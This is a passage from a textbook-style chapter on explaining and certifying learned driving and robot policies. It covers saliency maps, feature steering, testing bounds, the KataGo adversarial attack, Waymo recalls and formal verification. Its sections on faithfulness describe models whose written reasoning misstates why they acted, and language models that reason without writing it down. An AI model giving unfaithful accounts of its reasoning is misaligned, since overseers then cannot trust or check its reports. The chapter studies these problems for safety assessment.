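A saliency map marks the parts of the input to which an action is most sensitive. To make one for a decision to brake, an engineer runs the camera image through the network to get a score for braking. She then computes the *gradient* of that score with respect to the input, which measures how much the score would change with a slight increase in each pixel's red, green or blue value. The software that trains networks can compute this in one backward pass. She takes the absolute value of each number, combines the three numbers for each pixel and displays the result as a heat map over the image.

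For the toy policy, she can read the gradient off the formulas. It is −0.15 for the gap and 0.75 for the closing speed when the first unit is active, and −0.02 and 0.1 when only the second is. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the present input. If a limiter already holds braking at its maximum, making a pixel slightly brighter does not change the braking, so the map is blank even though a stationary lorry is the reason for braking.

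A map also shows only where the network is sensitive. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) object in *Driving the Wrong Way* that it does not show what the network has learned to represent there. A bright patch on a cyclist might mean that the network recognises a person to avoid, or that it has mistaken the reflective jacket for a road sign.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and drew the maps again. Since this destroys what the classifier has learned, a map that explains its decisions should change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that draws sharper pictures, still outlined the object after the upper layers had become random. It was largely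 detecting edges in the image, and viewers had mistaken the outline for evidence of good reasoning.

In 2020, Atrey and colleagues raised similar doubts about saliency maps of game-playing agents. In the Atari game Breakout, a player can score highly by digging a tunnel through a wall of bricks and sending the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, and earlier researchers had concluded that the agent understood the tunnel's value. Atrey and colleagues edited the game to move the tunnel sideways. If the agent had learned what a tunnel is, the highlighted area should have moved with it, but it did not reliably do so. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them.

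Later work extended the criticism to newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the day, found "activity" related to emotion. The paper describes similar false findings in AI, where several methods, including some that test causes, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit alternative to rule out. One such check is to run the same method on an untrained copy of the network, which some researchers who study robot policies now do.

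### Looking for features inside the policy

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network through its internal workings instead of its inputs and outputs. Its most common tool for policies is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the list of numbers x that a layer outputs and rebuilds it as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

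Each direction uᵢ is a *feature*, αᵢ is how active it is, and b is a constant. There are more features than numbers in x, often several times more. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + … + αₘ). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises activity with weight λ, so that only a few features are active at once. Given enough examples of the two-number layer above, a sparse autoencoder should find the three directions for the red light, the cyclist and the stop line. It does not name them, so a person or an automatic rule has to work out what each feature means.

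After naming a feature, researchers can test whether the name is accurate by *activation steering*. They hold the feature at a high value while the policy runs and check whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from the name. Unlike a heat map, steering can show that a feature affects the policy's action.

Ahmed and colleagues applied both steps to robot arms. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closes next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature was active. The name also had to hold in runs not used to choose it. On OpenVLA, some names held even for an unseen task, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no names. Steering then moved the simulated arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For those 12, the share of steps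 in that direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent, while random steering directions of equal strength barely moved the arm.

On π0.5, another robot policy, steering also moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Steering with the feature named for motion in the positive x direction reduced the share of steps with that motion from 36 to 6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the name correctly predicts the coming motion, and they attribute the reversal to how this policy encodes its decisions. An engineer who relied on the name to correct the robot would have moved it the wrong way.

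They also used the named features to detect failures. On π0.5 in simulation, their monitor caught 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. A monitor that used all the layer's numbers, without names, caught 95 per cent, with false alarms in 6 per cent, so using named features did not make detection worse. Explaining the failures was much harder. A language model turned the record of active features into a short diagnosis, which gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. Even a correct diagnosis that no "bowl grasped" feature was active may not show whether the arm missed the bowl or dropped it.

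Researchers disagree about how far features carry over to new situations. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues had earlier classed at most one feature in ten as general and the rest as tied to particular episodes or scenes. They attribute this result to the earlier study's method, which averaged all the numbers from one camera frame before looking for features. Their own results support their view, but only for concepts on a list they wrote themselves.

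Driving policies have produced similar results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner with a single front camera. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The planner receives the route instruction as an input, so it is unsurprising that the groups identified that instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy. When the team varied the inputs separately, the image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route instruction and the car's recent motion accounted for another 18.5 per cent. More convincingly, the team found features that responded when it edited traffic lights and stop signs in the images. Raising the activation of single features changed the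 planned path and the braking steadily and predictably.

Steering forces a feature to a high value regardless of the scene, so it shows what the feature can do rather than what it normally does. Motzkus and Bernhard test normal operation more directly by replacing a feature's value with its average over the data and measuring how the scores of candidate paths change. Without retraining the model, they then suppressed features linked to driving errors and improved its results for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Such a repair needs new tests, because a feature that contributes to one error may prevent another. Timing also matters, because steering a gripper towards closing helps at one moment and ruins the grasp at another. *SteerAct* (2026) therefore uses a feature's past activity to adjust the steering during a run.

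All these studies explain parts of a policy, and two of the best-known laboratories in the field have stopped making a complete explanation their main goal. The Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now favours safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still supports the larger goal, pointing to progress in finding simpler circuits that match what the network computes.

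Anthropic has had more success translating a language model's internal numbers into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe the numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. A description that loses too much information receives a low reward. The training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a false description receives the full reward if the second model can still recover the numbers from it. Lindsey's team considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to serve as the main safeguard. The evidence comes from language models, so a driving policy would need its own tests.

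### Reasons in the policy's own words

A vision-language-action model can produce its own explanation. It converts camera images into internal numbers, then generates text one word fragment at a time, basing each fragment on the images and the text so far. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 has a main part with 8.2 billion parameters and a smaller part, with 2.3 billion, that outputs the path. According to NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026), the model's text might be about moving left to give traffic cones more room. NVIDIA presents this text as a way to audit the car's decisions.

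Whether it can serve that purpose depends on how the text connects to the path. If o is the observation, z the text and a the action, the policy generates both with probability

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The last factor contains o as well as z, so the part of the policy that produces the path has access to the images and can produce the path without using the text. A policy might detect a red light, output "stopping for the red light" and stop because the car ahead has stopped. The text would be accurate about the scene and consistent with the action, but unfaithful because it gives the wrong reason for the stop.

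Training can teach a policy to justify actions instead of working them out. Developers need written reasons for thousands of recorded drives to train on, and they often have a large model write them after showing it what the driver did next. In a test reported in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), human raters found severe hallucinations in 50 per cent of the texts written with knowledge of the driver's path and in 29 per cent of those written without it. In one case, the model invented a mandatory-turn sign to justify a turn.

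Huang and colleagues propose withholding the possible paths until the model has produced a decision. In a multiple-choice test, one model picked the recorded path 28.1 per cent of the time when it was given the options at the start, and 56.6 per cent when it had to describe a plan first. Further training with the plan first raised the figure to 77.9 per cent. These results show that giving the options early harms the reasoning, but they do not show that the finished text controls a car.

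Some developers try to design a stronger connection between a policy's explanations and its actions. In *NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026), one model writes driving advice, and a second, smaller model uses that advice and images to plan a path. The advice can therefore influence the path, but it is not the only input. The advice may also reflect less reasoning than it appears to, because the first model receives a command, such as "keep straight" or "decelerate and stop", that Tao and colleagues derived from the recorded future path. They also show output from a large model that produced both the advice and the path without training for the task. In one scene, its text recommended slowing down for a stop sign, but its path kept a constant speed, advancing 2.55 metres at every step.

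To find out whether the text causes the path, an experimenter has to change the text and leave everything else alone:

1. She runs the policy on a scene several times and saves the texts and paths, because the output varies from run to run.
2. She keeps the images and overwrites one statement, for example "keep lane" with "turn right".
3. The policy generates any later statements afresh and then a new path.
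4. She compares the new paths with the old ones, and with paths produced after a harmless rewording.

Suppose an experimenter replaces a driving model's stated reasoning with a statement that the car should turn right. If the car still keeps its lane, the statement did not determine the path. If the car turns right, the statement has at least some influence. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a stricter standard, under which the observation may affect the action only through the text. For a single statement z′, this means p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′), where a is the action, o is the observation, z is the text, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets.

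A safe car should probably not meet that standard in full. "Turn right" does not specify the curve of the road, so the policy must get that from the images. A policy that followed its text completely would also act on every hallucination in it, and it may be better for a car to ignore "turn right" where there is only a wall. Developers therefore have to balance making the policy follow its stated reasons against letting it recover when those reasons are wrong. One possible compromise is for the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to determine its exact shape, with an independent check that can veto both.

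### The faithfulness study of July 2026

Foutter and colleagues first tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning. In 200 scenes, they had an annotator compare the reasoning texts that an Alpamayo model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a better path even when its text had not improved or had become worse. If the text had guided the path, the two should have improved together more consistently.

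Overwriting text is impractical during training, so the team turned to a weaker property that they could score, which is consistency. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short command such as "yield", and then outputs a path. They check five connections:

- from the camera image to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the command
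- from the command to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

A policy must pass all five checks to be faithful, but passing them does not prove that it is, because it may use the image to generate its text and its path separately.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged thousands of examples. On a sample of 100 texts, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the connection. The team then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to imitate these judgements. As a remedy, the team proposes rewarding the planner during reinforcement learning both for a path close to the human driver's and for text that Pinocchio accepts. Training used about 100,000 scenes from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 from Germany.

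| Reward during reinforcement learning | Average path error | Outputs that pass all five checks | Hazard scenes with a matching response in text and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | not tested |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 4.5% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning, scored by a model | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 4.5% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 7.6% |

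The remedy made the outputs more consistent but slightly less accurate, and nearly four in ten still failed at least one check. The same Gemini model that supplied Pinocchio's training labels also scored the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. The version trained to agree with expert reasoning did better on the two connections closest to the image, which suggests that Pinocchio is better at comparing text with a path than at detecting what is in the scene.

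For the last column, the team used Gemini to add a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner's text responded properly in 18.2 per cent and its path in 31.8 per cent, so the planner changed course more often than its text gave the reason. Text and path matched in 7.6 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three, which chance could easily produce. If the planner's text and path had responded independently, both would have responded in about four scenes. The test therefore provides hardly any evidence that the text drove the path. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo's text described yielding, but its path steered without slowing down.

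Foutter and colleagues tested single predictions, not closed-loop driving, and they acknowledge that a planner with perfectly consistent text could still compute its path some other way, as the models in *CausalDriveBench* largely seem to do. Training for consistency makes contradictions between text and path rarer, but these contradictions are a useful warning sign, and once the obvious ones are gone, an unfaithful text is harder to recognise. This problem may grow as models improve. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's latest language model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and a driving model that gained this ability would depend even less on its text.

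### Does safety need explanations at all?

Some people conclude that developers should measure what a policy does rather than try to explain why it does it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine offers a precedent, because doctors saw that aspirin worked and prescribed it for most of a century before anyone knew how. European road approval, which uses scenario tests, already tends toward this approach. Explanations also carry a risk, because a plausible but unfaithful one may persuade a safety driver to relax or an assessor to skip a test.

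Amodei, who heads Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He calls people's lack of understanding of the AI they build "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and wants to understand how models work before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The comparison with medicine supports him in one respect. A drug trial tests a fixed substance, whereas developers keep retraining driving policies, which changes their weights. Good results for the old version apply to the new one only if both behave alike in the situations that matter, and nobody can confirm that from the old results alone.

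Measured outcomes also cover only the conditions that have been tested. If every test flight with the landing gear down ends in a normal landing, a ground-warning network that has learned to stay silent whenever the gear is down will pass all of those tests. An engineer who found that gear position strongly affected the warning would know which test to run next. The safety driver in Kenny and colleagues' cyclist tests used information from the display in a similar way.

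The two sides disagree more about how much to rely on today's explanations than about the value of understanding. An engineer who uses an explanation to choose the next test loses little if it is wrong. If she simulates a dangerous descent with the gear down and the warning sounds, she has lost an afternoon, but if the warning fails to sound, she has found a fault that random testing might have missed for years. An authority that approves a policy because its stated reasons look sensible has no such protection, and neither the named features nor the written reasoning is accurate enough yet to justify approval on that basis.

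## How much testing would show that a policy is safe enough?

An assessor who cannot rely on a policy's explanations can still count its failures. This requires no knowledge of the weights, and elementary statistics gives the number of tests needed for any target failure rate. For failures as rare as fatal crashes, that number is usually more than a developer can run before launch.

### The zero-failure bound

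Suppose a policy fails each trial with probability p, and no trial affects another. It then passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, an engineer sets this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. This means that a policy with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 trials at most one time in twenty, not that this policy has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below 1 per cent.

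In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same calculation to the distance driven by self-driving cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred on the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty in a count of k events is about 1.96/√k of the count. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

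Aviation sets a much stricter limit for failures that could destroy a large aeroplane, usually one per billion flight hours. The bound then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft would still need 340 years. For failures with major effects, the limit is one in 100,000 hours. Testing to that limit takes 300,000 hours, which a hundred test units could complete in about four months. Testing can therefore support modest safety claims, but it cannot practically show that a policy meets the limit for failures that could destroy a passenger aircraft.

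### When the bound fails

The arithmetic is sound only if the trials are independent. Suppose a team completes 300 test drives without a failure, ten in each of 30 combinations of route, weather and traffic. If these conditions largely determine whether the car fails, each group of ten drives amounts to one trial. The team then has about 30 trials, and the bound is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

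Test conditions must also match the conditions in which the policy will be used. A hundred million miles of driving in dry Phoenix reveal little about how a policy handles snow in Boston, and more miles in Phoenix would not help. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled runs to identify states from which a policy stays safe with a stated probability. It assumes that the runs sampled in training represent those in deployment, and calls this assumption "trivial". That may be true in a simulated benchmark, but on a public road this is probably the hardest condition to satisfy.

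Finally, the policy must stay the same, so strictly the count of clean miles returns to zero each time the developer retrains the network. A developer that released a new version every three months and wanted 275 million miles for each would need a fleet that drove 1.1 billion miles a year. In practice, developers argue that most of the old evidence carries over because the new version behaves like the old one. They can support this by running recorded drives through both versions and comparing the outputs, but a recording does not react to the new version's actions. The argument is weakest after a large change.

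### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The zero-failure bound does not account for what engineers knew before testing, such as a good record in simulation. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, together called the *prior*, and updates them with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and an optimistic one can determine the result before any testing. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011 to limit this danger. The assessor commits to only one or two statements about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

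Take an assessor who believes, with probability θ, that a car's death rate is no higher than ε per mile. She wants to know how confident she can be that it is below the human rate, p. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε. It puts the remaining probability just above p, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the most likely to get through testing. After m miles without a death, her confidence is

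θe^(−εm) / (θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−pm))

Let ε be a tenth of the human rate. If she starts out 90 per cent sure, she needs about 76 million clean miles to reach 95 per cent, far fewer than the 275 million required by the zero-failure bound. If she starts out 50 per cent sure, she needs about 300 million, slightly more than the bound. The saving in the first case comes entirely from her stronger initial belief. The two results are not strictly comparable, because her 95 per cent is the probability that the car is safe enough, whereas the classical 95 per cent means that a car that is not safe enough would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time.

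That belief needs to be justified. An independent emergency brake that engineers have thoroughly checked would be a good reason to start at 90 per cent. Promising simulation results for a large end-to-end network are a much weaker reason, and the assessor must not count them again as test evidence. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road testing in 2019 and expected it to reduce the required testing substantially only where the design justifies strong confidence in safety before the tests begin.

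### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A developer can run thousands of simulated drives at once, but most of them will be as uneventful as real ones. *Adaptive stress testing*, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for prototypes of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, uses simulation to search for failures. A second learning agent controls the surroundings, choosing at each step how the other aircraft turns or how large a sensor error is. It receives a large reward for causing a near-collision and a penalty for every unlikely choice, based on the logarithm of that choice's probability. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, this steers the agent towards the most likely route to failure and away from absurd cases in which every sensor breaks at once.

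This gives engineers a specific sequence of events to study, but not a failure rate. If the search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed them.

*Importance sampling* estimates a failure rate from fewer simulations. The simulator draws situations x from an altered distribution q, in which dangerous events are more common than in the real distribution p. The estimate weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one drive in 10,000, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The true rate is one collision per million drives, so it would take about 100 million simulated drives to see 100 collisions. If the simulator makes a pedestrian step out in half the drives, 20,000 drives produce about 100 collisions. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or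 one in a million, which matches the true rate.

Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a related method made safety evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. A speedup of this size would make even RAND's distances practical to test, but only for the dangers that the engineers thought to make more common. If the car also fails when a mattress falls off a lorry, and q doesn't make that event more common, the estimate will probably omit those failures and still look precise.

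The larger limit is how closely the simulator matches reality. In the pedestrian example, suppose the simulated car hits one pedestrian in a hundred at dusk, but with a real camera it would hit five. The true rate is then five times the estimate, and more simulated drives would not correct the error. Developers can check a simulator by recreating real drives in it and comparing the outcomes. This works best for ordinary situations, because developers have few recordings of the rare ones they built the simulator to study.

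### Certificates for policies nobody can read

Two methods published in 2026 turn such tests into a formal decision about a trained policy. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, start from a "contract" that specifies the disturbances a controller must withstand, such as sensor noise and delays. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of situations drawn from the contract. The procedure has four steps:

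1. A search program simulates the policy under different disturbances, concentrating on the border between success and failure and on disturbances that the contract makes likely.
2. A small network predicts from these results how likely the policy is to be unsafe.
3. The team applies the same network to about 500 other policies whose failure rates it has measured separately, and works out how far the predictions understate the danger. It adds this margin to the new prediction.
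4. If the total is at most 5 per cent, the policy goes into service. If the prediction alone exceeds 5 per cent, the operator rejects the policy. In between, the method abstains, and a conventional controller runs the plant.

The method is guaranteed to approve an unsafe policy at most 10 per cent of the time. In tests on a simulated papermaking line and a standard simulated chemical plant, Jang and colleagues found that 4.4 per cent of its approvals were wrong, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. It reached a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of policies, and its search used 152 simulated runs per policy, roughly half as many as most alternatives.

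The 10 per cent limit applies to the chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved. A method that approved only 20 policies in 100 could meet this limit even if half of those 20 were unsafe, so the measured 4.4 per cent is more informative than the guarantee. The result also depends on the contract. When real disturbances differed from the contract by 30 per cent, wrong approvals rose to 19.4 per cent, though regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2 per cent. Jang and colleagues intend the method for industrial plants with a reliable backup controller and advise against using it to replace certification in aviation or medicine.

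*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who can send observations to a supplier's policy and receive actions but cannot inspect its internals. An episode is a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. The buyer runs 10,000 independent episodes and computes an exact upper bound on the failure rate, which generalises the zero-failure bound to tests with some failures. The policy passes if the bound is at most 5 per cent.

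The team trained four policies for each of three simulated robot tasks, using two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and TRPO, and a Lagrangian variant of each that penalises safety violations during training. Even without added noise, only two of the twelve policies passed.

| Robot and training method | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety limit | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
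| Four-legged robot, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Four-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Car-like robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Simple point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would have accepted the first policy, even though it almost always broke the safety limit. The car-like robot failed because its observed rate of 4.6 per cent was too close to the 5 per cent threshold to rule out a true rate above it.

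GS and colleagues found that adding random noise at 10 per cent of the normal range to the point robot's actions hardly changed its failure rate, but adding it to the observations as well raised the rate to 68 per cent. A certificate of this kind therefore means little without the noise level at which the policy was tested. The thresholds are also much looser than those in transport. A 5 per cent failure rate may be tolerable for a trial run in a factory, but it would be unacceptable for a car to fail on one journey in twenty.

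### How a superhuman Go program lost to amateurs

The best-known case of good average performance hiding a serious weakness comes from the board game Go. By 2022 the open-source program KataGo played far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained an opponent solely to beat it. This *adversarial policy* won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it otherwise played poorly.

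It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. The strategy was simple enough for a person to learn. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. It also worked against other Go programs, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

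KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and in 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which found another version of the same trick. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without exposing the problem, because neither side had a reason to steer towards it.

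Ordinary road users do not search for a car's weaknesses, so the 97 per cent figure has no direct equivalent in traffic. But a car can also have weaknesses in situations that routinely occur in traffic.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has some of the best crash statistics in the industry. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. Allowing for chance, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be as high as about nine, which is still less than a sixth of the human figure. Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

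Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and other researchers can repeat the analysis. The human figure for serious crashes is not corrected for unreported ones, which if anything makes Waymo's advantage look smaller. But that figure excludes freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Deaths alone would prove little so far, because at RAND's rate for human drivers, only about three would be expected over this distance.

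None of these figures showed how the cars behaved near school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to stay stopped. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after a software release dated 20 August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes misjudged that it was in the way and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and this change interacted with an existing feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so the miles driven on earlier versions were no evidence that the updated software was free of the fault.

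Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. Violations that don't cause a collision don't raise the crash rate, however dangerous they are. In one Austin incident, the car drove on while a student was still crossing the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Every car ran the same software, so the whole fleet had the fault within weeks.

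Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The Robot Report notes that, according to the district, five of them came after Waymo had promised that updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools.

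The violations continued, though not always for the same reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving policy alone would have missed this, because the remote assistant made the error. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the incident is not evidence that Waymo's cars handle school buses worse than people do.

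In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the company's fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA's summary keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo said it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

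Stronger evidence would come from counting encounters with stopped school buses. By the zero-failure bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation, all with the current software, to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car wrongly passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. That is a small number for a fleet of this size, and the company could publish the count. Eight months without a citation are much harder to interpret, because they include the summer holidays and because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

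Waymo's other recalls follow a similar pattern. *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 had driven into freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. California then banned the cars from its freeways. At the end of November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for this fault and once because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. For now, Waymo is addressing the closed-lane fault by keeping the cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain but does not correct the policy.

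## What can be proved about a policy, and where does proof stop?

Tests can miss a fault that appears only in a small set of situations, as the developers of KataGo and Waymo discovered. Formal verification can cover every situation in a defined set, including those nobody thought to test. It already does this for small networks with a few numerical inputs, but it can prove far less about long stretches of driving or flying, or about policies that rely on cameras.

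### Proving something about one decision

The simplest problem concerns a single decision. An engineer specifies a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and a program called a *verifier* tries to prove that no x in X gives an output f(x) in Y. For the ground-warning network discussed under certification, X could contain every input with a height below 150 metres and a sink rate above 10 metres per second, with the landing gear up or down, and Y would contain only "no warning". If the network had learned to give no warning when the gear is down, the proof would fail and the verifier could return an input that triggers the fault.

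Some verifiers search directly for such an example, called a *counterexample*. Others compute the *reachable set*, which contains every output the network can produce from X. The exact set is usually too complicated, so they compute a simpler, larger set that is certain to contain it, called an *over-approximation*. If this larger set does not overlap Y, the policy is safe everywhere in X. If the two sets partly overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap. If the larger set lies entirely inside Y, every input in X leads to an unsafe output. Marzari and colleagues define this approach so that only this last case counts as a violation, although a single unsafe input is enough to make a policy unsafe.

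Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, call a verifier *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it always returns a correct yes or no. A verifier that relies on over-approximation alone is sound but incomplete.

A network with one input and two units shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for inputs x between −1 and 1, and outputs below −0.5 are unsafe. The crudest verification method bounds each unit separately. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. That range includes unsafe values, so these bounds cannot establish whether the network is safe. The true range is only 0 to 1, because y equals x + 1 when x is negative and stays at 1 when x is positive. The crude lower bound is too low because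 it combines the minimum of ReLU(x + 1), at x = −1, with the maximum of ReLU(x), at x = 1, and no single input produces both.

The verifier can get a tighter range by splitting the inputs at x = 0. On the left, ReLU(x) is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. On the right, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. The combined range of 0 to 2 is still wider than the true range, but it proves that y never falls below −0.5.

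### Why splitting can take too long

The split at zero settled whether the unit ReLU(x) was on or off. The other unit needed no split, because x + 1 is never negative in this range. A larger network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ cases, since each unit can be on or off. Thirty undecided units can therefore produce more than a billion cases. Standard software can check each case quickly, because the network reduces to a linear formula within it, but there may be far too many cases to check.

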